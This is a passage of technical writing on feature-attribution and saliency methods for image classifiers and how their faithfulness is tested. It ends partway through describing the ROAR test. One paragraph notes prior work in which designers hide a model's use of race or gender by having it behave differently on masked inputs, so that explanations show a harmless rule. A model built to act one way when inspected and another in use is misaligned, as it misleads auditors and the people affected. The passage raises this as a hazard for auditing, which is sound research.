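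A search can also find masks that fool the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask had structured swirls around the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. They reduced the problem by learning a coarse 28 by 28 mask, enlarging it, penalising roughness and shifting it slightly at random during the search. Without such limits, a learned mask may show how to confuse the classifier but reveal little about the features it normally uses.

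### Why a drop in the score may mislead

The swirls are an extreme case of a problem that affects every method in this section. The objection has four premises:

1. A removal method compares the score for the original image with the score for an altered one.
2. The difference measures the importance of the hidden feature only if losing that feature is the only change that matters to the classifier.
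3. Hiding a feature also adds something, such as a grey square with sharp edges, and the training images contained few or no pictures like that.
4. Training adjusts a network's answers on images like the training images and leaves its answers on very different images largely uncontrolled.

A drop in the score may therefore come from the strangeness of the mask rather than the loss of the feature. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives an example from a language model. If a sentiment classifier's training data never include the symbol that stands for a missing word, the way it scores that symbol depends on its initial weights and training settings, because nothing in the data determines it.

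Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and running ResNet-50 on the results. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the predictions shifted toward a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least salient patches first, so losing important features can't be the main reason for the changes.

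This is strong evidence against scattering many small black patches over an image, but weaker evidence against sliding a single square. Zeiler and Fergus moved the same grey square across the photograph of the Pomeranian, and the network still classified the photograph as "pomeranian" for most positions. The square's oddity alone therefore can't explain the large drop in score when it covered the face. RISE and LIME also average over many masks, which removes any effect that is the same for every mask, but not an effect that depends on where the hidden parts are.

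### The choice of fill

Even a classifier that handles masked images sensibly can give a different ranking for each fill. Suppose its score is 3·(1 − a) + 2·b, where a is the brightness of the snout and b the brightness of the watermark, both from 0 to 1. In the photograph, a is 0.1 and b is 0.8, because the snout is dark and the watermark is pale. The effects of replacing each region are:

| Fill | Drop at the snout | Drop at the watermark |
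|---|---|---|
| black (0) | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| mid-grey (0.5) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| white (1) | 2.7 | −0.4 |

The ranking of features depends on the colour used to fill the hidden region, because no fill is neutral for every feature. With a black fill, the watermark ranks as the most important feature, and hiding the snout slightly raises the score because black matches what the classifier looks for in a snout even better than the original colour does. The snout ranks first when the fill is grey or white.

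Jain and colleagues found severe disagreement of this kind in a real network. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fills (black, white and six saturated colours) over 10,000 images, and counted how many of the highest-ranked regions each of the 28 pairs of fills shared. The lists agreed little more than randomly generated ones. This overlap shows that changing the fill greatly altered the ranking, but not that it reversed it. Still, someone using a single colour could not tell from the map that another would have picked out different regions.

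### Blurring, inpainting and training with masks

Blurring a region avoids hard edges and foreign colours, and Fong and Vedaldi used it for most of their maps. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but didn't remove it. Blurring also leaves some information in the image. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the category of a completely blurred photograph, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often recover the details of a small blurred region from what remains. A small drop in the score after blurring may therefore mean that the region is unimportant or that the blur hid too little of it.

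Inpainting replaces the hidden region with plausible content from a generative model. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the aim as an average over what could have been there:

P(c | visible part) = average of P(c | visible part, fill) over plausible fills.

They compared six fills: the mean colour, blur, random noise, the local average colour, and two generative neural networks that complete images. The three fills that take account of the surroundings produced maps more concentrated on the object. Over 1,971 images, the strongest generative model left the smallest share of the map outside the box around the object. That measure favours maps that look right to people, and a correct map would score badly if the classifier relied on the background. In a second test, their method needed fewer pixels to lower the classifier's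 score, but they acknowledge that using the same generative model for the map and the test may have favoured their method.

Inpainting works best for a feature that the rest of the picture does not predict. If a watermark on grass is removed, the generative model will probably paint grass in its place, and the drop in score will show how much the watermark contributed. But if a dog's snout is removed, the model may well paint another snout, and the drop will be close to 0. That is the correct answer to the question in the formula, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores snouts. Generative models can also add errors. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found artefacts when one filled in 90% of an image.

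Training with masks makes the altered images familiar to the network. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions were then much more robust to removing parts of an image. But retraining produces a different classifier. A map of the retrained network is useful to someone who plans to use that network, but it may not apply to the original, especially since training on images with missing parts could teach a network to rely on more features.

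Vision transformers need no fill, because they can process any number of patches. The program deletes the vectors for the hidden patches before the first attention layer and leaves the others with their original position information. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one when patches were deleted this way. A transformer trained on complete images has also never been trained on a shortened set of patches, but retraining it with missing patches made little difference, which suggests that the unfamiliarity does little harm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples in which transformers with deleted patches classify correctly and ResNet-50, given masked images, does not.

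The benefit is smaller if the experimenter only paints the patches black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. After they blacked out irrelevant areas, the model classified the scan as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. To reduce this bias, they leave the network unchanged and learn a linear correction to its output scores, so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the complete image as closely as possible. They report better LIME explanations on the brain scans. However, the correction is also trained on masks that cover the tumour, where the prediction should change, so it may also hide some real effects.

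### Models that only return scores

Occlusion, RISE and LIME only require submitting images to the model and reading its outputs. Learned masks also require gradients, even though Fong and Vedaldi's title refers to "black boxes". The search used by Chang and colleagues requires gradients too.

| Method | Runs per image in published use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (64-pixel square, 8-pixel steps) | 441 | scores |
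| LIME | 1,000 | scores |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | scores |
| Learned mask | 300, each forward and backward | scores and gradients |

This matters when a company offers a classifier as an online service and keeps the weights private. An outside researcher can't compute an input gradient or a Grad-CAM map, but can still hide parts of an image and compare the scores. LIME can still work if the service returns only a label, though each answer then carries less information. The number of requests can be a serious obstacle, since explaining 100 images with 8,000 masks each takes 800,000 requests. Fel describes a method based on Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. Its masks are spread more evenly than random ones, and it takes half the computing time of the best earlier methods.

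Outsiders also have fewer ways to answer the off-distribution objection when a model is closed. They can still blur or inpaint the image, or apply the linear correction of Sridhar and colleagues, which needs only the output scores. Retraining the network or deleting patch vectors requires control of the model.

An outsider also has to consider deliberate deception. Sridhar and colleagues point to earlier work in which a designer hides a model's use of attributes such as race or gender by exploiting the fact that masked inputs look unusual. Such a model can follow one rule for ordinary inputs and a harmless one for inputs that look masked, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. Realistic fills should make this harder, because the model has to tell the two kinds of input apart.

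## Contribution: sharing out the score among the pixels

LIME split the 3 points for the snout and ears equally, but only under one choice of weighting. Another group of methods starts from a fixed total and divides it among the pixels. The total is usually the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score. In removal methods the baseline filled one hidden region at a time, whereas here it is a complete second image. An attribution is complete if

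Σ_i a_i = F(x) − F(x′),

where F is the model's output, x the image, x′ the baseline and a_i the attribution of pixel i.

The classifier scores 6 with all four regions present and 0 with none, so a complete attribution has to add up to 6. The occlusion values (0, 0, 1 and 2) add up to only 3.

Completeness lets a user add up the attributions over any group of pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) did the same with pairs of atoms, for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. In one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

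### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the gradient over many images between the baseline and the photograph:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the expression x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x. If the baseline is black, the photograph gradually brightens to normal.

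In the four-region example, if the baseline has every region absent, all four regions have the value α at step α, so snout + ears is 2α. Until α reaches 0.5, this sum is below 1 and the gradient at the snout is 3. After that the term is saturated and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1.5 for the snout, and likewise for the ears. The gradients at the tail and the watermark are 1 and 2 all along the path. The attributions are therefore 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 2, which add up to 6.

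A program approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise users to compare the total with the correct value and add steps if the gap is too large. This check catches numerical errors, but a correct total doesn't show that the individual shares are correct.

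They tried the method on an ImageNet classifier and judged by eye that it picked out distinctive features better than gradient × input did. They also applied it to retinal photographs that a network had graded for diabetic eye disease. The map marked a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative values inside each lesion and positive values around its edge, and they concluded that the network focused on the boundary. However, the values are measured relative to a black image, and a different baseline could change their signs.

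### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the economics of sharing a cost or a payoff among several participants. For images, the participants are pixels or regions. Start with every region absent, add the regions one at a time in some order, and credit each region with the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_orders [f(regions before i, plus i) − f(regions before i)],

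where n is the number of regions. Four regions have 24 orders. The snout adds 3 points in the 12 orders where it arrives before the ears and nothing in the other 12, so its value is 1.5. The ears also get 1.5. The tail always adds 1 and the watermark always adds 2, so the result matches integrated gradients.

The two methods agree here because the snout and ears have the same role and the same value. Suppose instead that the snout is faint, with a value of 0.5, while the ears are fully visible. Along the straight path, snout + ears is 1.5α, which reaches 1 when α is 2/3. Integrated gradients gives the snout 0.5 × 3 × 2/3 = 1 point and the ears 2. For the Shapley values, the snout adds 1.5 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 0.75, and the ears get 2.25. Under both methods, the points add up to 3.

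Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients increases both inputs gradually and together along a straight path. Since x₁ is always the smaller number on that path, it gets the whole change of 1. Shapley values bring in each input completely, one at a time, and give each ½ because neither can raise the minimum while the other is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective", and the meaning of "contribution" doesn't determine which is right.

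*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. Its values usually add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction, so the reference is a set of inputs instead of a single image. Exact computation is infeasible for pixels, since those in a 100 by 100 image can be added in 10,000 factorial orders. Programs therefore group pixels into regions and sample the orders. With 50 regions, each sampled order takes about 50 runs of the network. Adding regions one at a time also produces strange partial images, which cause the same off-distribution problems as removal methods. Integrated gradients avoids hard-edged patches, but the nearly black images early in its path are unusual too.

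### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score in one backward pass. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to make the maps that led them to the copyright tags on horse photographs. The class score is the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its weighted sum:

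R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj) · R_j,

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixels' shares add up to the score.

If a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1, the inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a sum of 5. If the neuron has a relevance of 10, the first input receives 6/5 × 10 = 12 and the second receives −1/5 × 10 = −2, which add up to the original 10.

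The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the same relevance of 10 would split into 600 and −590. Practical versions of LRP either add a small number to the denominator, so relevance is no longer exactly conserved, or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the image and a baseline, and passes back the differences between the two runs. It uses the average slope of each unit between its baseline value and its actual value, whereas backpropagation uses the slope at a single point. In the four-region example, snout + ears rises from 0 to 2 while 3·min(1, snout + ears) rises from 0 to 3. The average slope is 1.5, so the snout and ears each get 1.5 points despite the saturation.

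LRP and DeepLIFT work layer by layer, and their results can depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

- Network 1: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network 2: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The outputs are equal for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both are 1, and a baseline of (0, 0) gives these attributions:

| Method | Network 1 (x₁, x₂) | Network 2 (x₁, x₂) |
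|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In network 1, the last unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so LRP splits the score of 1 into 3/2 and −1/2. In network 2, an earlier unit has already subtracted the constant, so the last unit receives 2 and −1.

The LRP rule above shares relevance among the inputs only. If the constant also gets a share, the inputs get 3 and −1 in both networks, but these no longer add up to the score of 1. In a ReLU network, this version is the same as gradient × input, because dividing each unit's relevance by its activation gives the ordinary gradient. It therefore again assigns zero to a saturated snout and ears.

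### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that empirical tests can't separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered images. They therefore chose a method by listing axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Each axiom rules some methods out, but leaves something undecided:

| Axiom | Requirement | Excludes, for example | Leaves open |
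|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The values add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Occlusion and input gradients | How to divide the total |
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the output gets 0 | RISE, which gave the grass 3.75 | The shares of all other pixels |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs get identical maps | LRP and DeepLIFT | Which map they should get |
| Linearity | The map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps | Grad-CAM, which replaces negative totals with 0 | How to divide a term such as min(1, snout + ears) |
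| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal shares | Adding the snout before the ears in every case | Interchangeable features with unequal values |

Completeness implies a weaker axiom, which says that if the image and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Input gradients can violate this axiom when the score is saturated. The dummy axiom is reasonable but rarely matters for photographs, because a deep network's score usually depends at least slightly on every pixel. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains linearity using ensembles. If an ensemble's score is a weighted sum of several models' scores, a pixel's attribution should be the same weighted sum of its attributions in those models.

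Implementation invariance is the most debatable of these axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without it, attributions might carry information about the architecture. That is a fault if the user wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but some of that information may be useful to someone who wants to know how a particular network calculates the output.

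More than one method satisfies all five axioms. Any path from the baseline to the image gives a complete, linear attribution that satisfies the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. For example, a path that brings in the snout first gives it all 3 points and the ears none. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry, the fifth axiom. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy all five and can give different numbers, as the faint snout showed.

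In a similar theorem for SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* states that only the Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other properties. Absent features must get 0, and if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, that feature's attribution must not fall (consistency). But as stated, these conditions don't force an equal split. Crediting regions in one fixed order, with the snout always before the ears, also satisfies them all, so symmetry has to be a separate requirement.

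*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each uniqueness result for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that the axioms determine the attribution for a given path, and then uses a generative model to choose the path. This removes the arbitrary choice by hand, but the map now depends on how well the generative model represents images.

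Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. They show that any method with these properties must give

φ(x, F) = ∇F(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, remainder),

where x₀ can be any chosen point and the remainder is what a linear approximation at x₀ misses. For a linear model the remainder is zero, and the attribution is gradient × input, measured from the baseline. For a curved model with pixel values between 0 and 1, they bound the size of the remainder's attribution by L·d·M/2. Here M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of inputs, and L limits how fast the attribution can change when the model changes.

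They suggest that known faults of gradient × input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may therefore carry over to all these methods. The bound is weak support for this because it grows with the number of inputs, and a ReLU network has kinks where the curvature is unlimited. In the four-region example, gradient × input gives the snout 0 and integrated gradients gives it 1.5, so the remainder makes up the whole 1.5.

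Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They start with simple models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, assign attributions to those, and build other models as sums of these box models. One way to attribute the boxes gives a pixel the model's average output when that pixel keeps its value and all the others vary. But someone still has to choose how to attribute the boxes, and different choices lead to different existing methods.

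### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradient by x_i − x′_i, so every black pixel gets 0 when the baseline is black. The same happens in gradient × input when black has the value 0. The result is still complete, because the baseline has the same black pixels and their effect cancels out of the total.

For example, the classifier from the discussion of fills computes the score 3·(1 − a) + 2·b, where a is the brightness of the snout and b is the brightness of the watermark. A darker snout or a paler watermark raises the score. In a photograph where a is 0 and b is 0.8, the score is 4.6.

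| Baseline | Baseline score | Snout | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| all black | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| all white | 2 | 3 | −0.4 |
| white at the snout, black at the watermark | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. Here only the third row meets that condition, and no single-colour baseline could. They note that a black image has a near-zero score in most image networks, so it meets the condition, but black pixels in a photograph still get none of the score. They also warn that an image of one object with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for another object. That image would meet the condition too, but the map would then include features of the baseline.

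A test by Kindermans and colleagues, described in *Saliency Maps*, also concerns the baseline. They added the same constant to every image and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but the integrated-gradients maps changed, which *Saliency Maps* counts as a sign of unreliability. However, a baseline of zeros no longer stands for the same picture after the images shift. Moving the baseline by the same constant restores the original map, so the test shows how much the maps depend on the baseline and doesn't reveal a separate fault in the method.

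The choice of baseline has a large effect on real photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 on a measure of faithfulness (higher is better) with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied less, from 0.314 to 0.345. Tests of faithfulness like this one also need a baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of the test's baseline can change which method scores best, even for linear models.

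One remedy, described in *FRInGe* (2026), is expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from a set such as the training images. Few pixels match every baseline, so black pixels can get credit. The map then explains how the photograph differs from a typical one rather than from an empty one.

For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. The baseline should have a score near zero for the category, look like a plausible scan, and closely resemble the scan under study. For a scan with a tumour, the baseline would be the same scan without the tumour. This avoids treating black as the absence of disease when dark tissue may itself be a symptom. The approach relies on a generative model to produce the healthy version, and any error in that version affects the map.

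### The impossibility theorems

Even with a suitable baseline, a complete attribution may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. These include predicting how a model reacts to small changes in a feature, detecting spurious cues, and finding what someone would have to change to get a different decision.

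Apart from completeness and linearity, the main assumption is that the set of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. Linearity here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the attribution of feature j as F_j(x_j) − F_j(x′_j), which depends only on the function's values at the two endpoints, however it behaves between them.

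Suppose a score depends on the brightness t of one pixel, with t = 0 in the baseline and t = 1 in the photograph. In model A, the score equals t. In model B, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at t = 1. The attribution is 1 in both models, but slightly darkening the pixel in the photograph lowers the score in model A and raises it in model B. Anyone who predicts the effect of darkening from the attribution alone must make the same prediction for both models, and will be wrong about one. Guessing at random doesn't help, because someone who guesses "lowers" with probability p is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B.

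Attribution can miss spurious cues in the same way. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the same score with a full watermark as with none, but a very different score with a faint one. When the photograph has the full watermark, the watermark's attribution is 0. A developer might then conclude that watermarks are harmless, although fading the mark slightly would change the score.

The attribution in these examples is correct as a measure of how much the score changed between the baseline and the image. The input gradient would distinguish models A and B, with slopes of 1 and −1, but it wouldn't measure the change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. A simple procedure that runs the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can then outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, a developer who wants to know what happens when a watermark fades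 can fade it and run the classifier.

The theorems show that models exist for which these methods fail, but not how often trained classifiers behave like model B. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines when an explanation narrows down what a model could be. With d features, the SHAP values provide d equations, but there are 2^d − 1 unknowns, one average output for each group of features. For four regions, this means 4 equations and 15 unknowns. The equations may still be informative if the class of possible models is limited enough.

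*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values become informative if they are guaranteed to stay nearly constant for similar inputs. This requires the model's output to be stable, and developers rarely have a guarantee of that. The paper recommends comparing SHAP values across many similar inputs, although this can still mislead if the features interact.

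*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) interprets the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues as a result about complicated functions, which we shouldn't expect simple attributions to summarise. Its own theorems show that attributions to individual features also fail for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving one number to the whole group instead. In the four-region example, the snout and ears together would get 3 points, exactly the drop when both disappear. A group value still doesn't show that either feature is enough by itself.

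The theorems also don't apply to methods that don't meet their assumptions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its result. It is therefore neither complete nor linear, and the theorems don't cover it, but this doesn't prove that it succeeds at the tasks.

Some researchers propose changing or replacing SHAP scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* reports that exact SHAP scores can mislead users about the relative influence of features in some models, and modifies the definition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue for methods built on logic. These can use abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision. If the four-region classifier says "dog" whenever the score is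 at least 3, there are three such sets: the snout alone, the ears alone, and the tail with the watermark. These sets show that the snout and ears can replace each other, which their shares of 1.5 each do not show. Proving such guarantees is far harder for a deep network that classifies photographs than for the four-region classifier.

Correlated features raise another problem when developers retrain a model. If snouts and ears nearly always appear together, one network may rely on snouts and another, equally accurate, on ears. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, uses this to argue that no ranking of correlated features can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across models at once. A map of one trained network isn't subject to this limit, which applies only to rankings meant to hold for several models.

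An attribution can also be faithful to the model and still highlight something unrelated to the category. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP all give credit to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose a classifier measures how pale an animal's coat is and subtracts the brightness of the grass to correct for the lighting. The grass may be equally bright on average for dogs and other animals, but the map will highlight it because the classifier uses it. A training rule that penalised every attribution outside the dog would push the classifier to drop this correction, although it isn't a spurious cue.

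## Faithfulness: testing a map against the model

The grass in the lighting example belongs on the map because the classifier uses it, although a viewer might take it for a mistake. Such a map is faithful, because it matches what the model relies on, but not plausible, because it doesn't match what people expect. A map of the four-region classifier that highlights only the dog and leaves out the watermark would be plausible but unfaithful.

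Studies that ask people to judge maps usually measure plausibility. *AIM* (2025), which adds learned masks to a network, showed 107 online participants pairs of Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, one from an ordinary ConvNeXt and one from a ConvNeXt with the masks, and asked which map focused better on the main object. Participants preferred the masked network's map in 70.7% of 2,675 choices. This is good evidence that the new maps look more object-centred, but it doesn't test whether the network relies on the highlighted pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether each gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. Nobody can tell from a map alone whether its information is correct, so an unfaithful map could get high ratings too.

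*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution maps for ImageNet photographs look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. A map that outlines a bird can therefore mislead. It seems a reasonable explanation for the label "bird", but an edge detector would draw the same outline for any network.

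### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes regions from the image one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the class score after each step. If the map ranks the regions well, the score falls early, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. An insertion test starts with every region absent and adds them back in the same order, so a larger area is better.

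The table applies both tests to the four-region classifier. The areas come from joining the scores with straight lines, one unit apart.

| Ranking | Order | Deletion scores | Area | Insertion scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | watermark, tail, snout, ears | 6, 4, 3, 3, 0 | 13 | 0, 2, 3, 6, 6 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | watermark, snout, ears, tail | 6, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 12 | 0, 2, 5, 5, 6 | 15 |
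| Snout first | snout, watermark, tail, ears | 6, 6, 4, 3, 0 | 16 | 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 17 |

The input gradient is 0 at the snout and the ears, so the deletion test removes them last, and the 3 points they contribute stay in the score until the final step. Integrated gradients gives each of them 1.5, so the test removes them before the tail. This lowers the deletion area to 12, the smallest that any order gives.

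The third ranking gives the largest possible insertion area, but its deletion area of 16 is close to the worst possible, 17. The two tests disagree because the snout and the ears can replace each other. Either one is enough to gain the 3 points, so the best insertion order adds the snout early and leaves the ears until last. Losing the 3 points requires deleting both, so the best deletion order puts them next to each other. A method can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other even if its map has no errors. Both tests also use only the order of the regions, so multiplying the watermark's attribution by 50 wouldn't change either result.

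On real photographs, the score after each deletion also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels and on how the network handles unfamiliar images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tried to limit the effect of unfamiliar images by replacing regions with patches from a blurred copy. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest attributions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images, one after another, and measured how fast the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

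That result is surprising, because guided backpropagation doesn't compute a true gradient and can give almost the same map for "cat" and "dog". The use of blurring as the fill may explain part of it, since blurring alters edges far more than smooth areas and guided backpropagation mostly highlights edges. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altering the regions differently would give different measurements.

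### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested a weaker requirement, that the map should change when random numbers replace what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working toward the pixels. After each step, they computed a new map and compared it with the original. Their measures included rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark.

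The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map. Input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods pass the test. However, Grad-CAM's structural similarity scores stayed about as high as those of the methods that failed, so whether it passes depends on the measure used.

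Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, so features of the photograph can remain visible whatever the gradient is. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In a reply cited by Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, argued that the signs carry meaning and that their method passes the test when the signs are kept. The drop in the signed correlation supports their argument, but many heat maps show only absolute values, and readers of those maps would have trouble telling the trained network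 from the random one.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks do no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should look different from the map for a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

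A network with one convolutional layer suggests why outlines appear even with random weights. A pixel's gradient in such a network depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. In a smooth part of the image, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradients are equal. At an edge, the set of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

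*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods. All the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to the random weights. The paper includes DeepLIFT in this group.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute what the failures mean in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a digit image contains only the digit, and that many ImageNet photographs contain one centred object. A map for a trained network should highlight that object, and a map for a random network may well do so too, because nothing else is there. The maps would then be similar because of the images, not the attribution method.

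They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from a map of everything visible. In one task, each image combined photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. They trained ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights.

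So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in some tasks, though the evidence is a set of example maps, without a similarity score over many images. This is consistent with the nearly identical cat and dog maps that Selvaraju and colleagues found. A network trained to ignore baboons may pass on little from the baboon's half of the image, whichever category the map is meant to explain, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network responds to both the cat and the dog. If so, guided backpropagation can show what a network responds to, but not which category the response supports.

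Binder and colleagues make two further objections. First, noise scores well. A map of random numbers has no correlation with any other map, so it would pass almost perfectly while containing no information. Raw gradients are noisy, which may account for part of their good result. Second, a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map gives the lake about 0 both before and after the randomisation. ResNet-34 also has "skip connections", which carry values past each group of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer near its output, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed much the same.

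They recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their second objection explains well why maps persist while the lower layers are intact. It explains less about guided backpropagation in the original experiment, where the maps persisted even after every layer was randomised.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests mix two effects: the loss of a feature, and the change in the network's output because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same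 way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, and most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these.

Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this comparison:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
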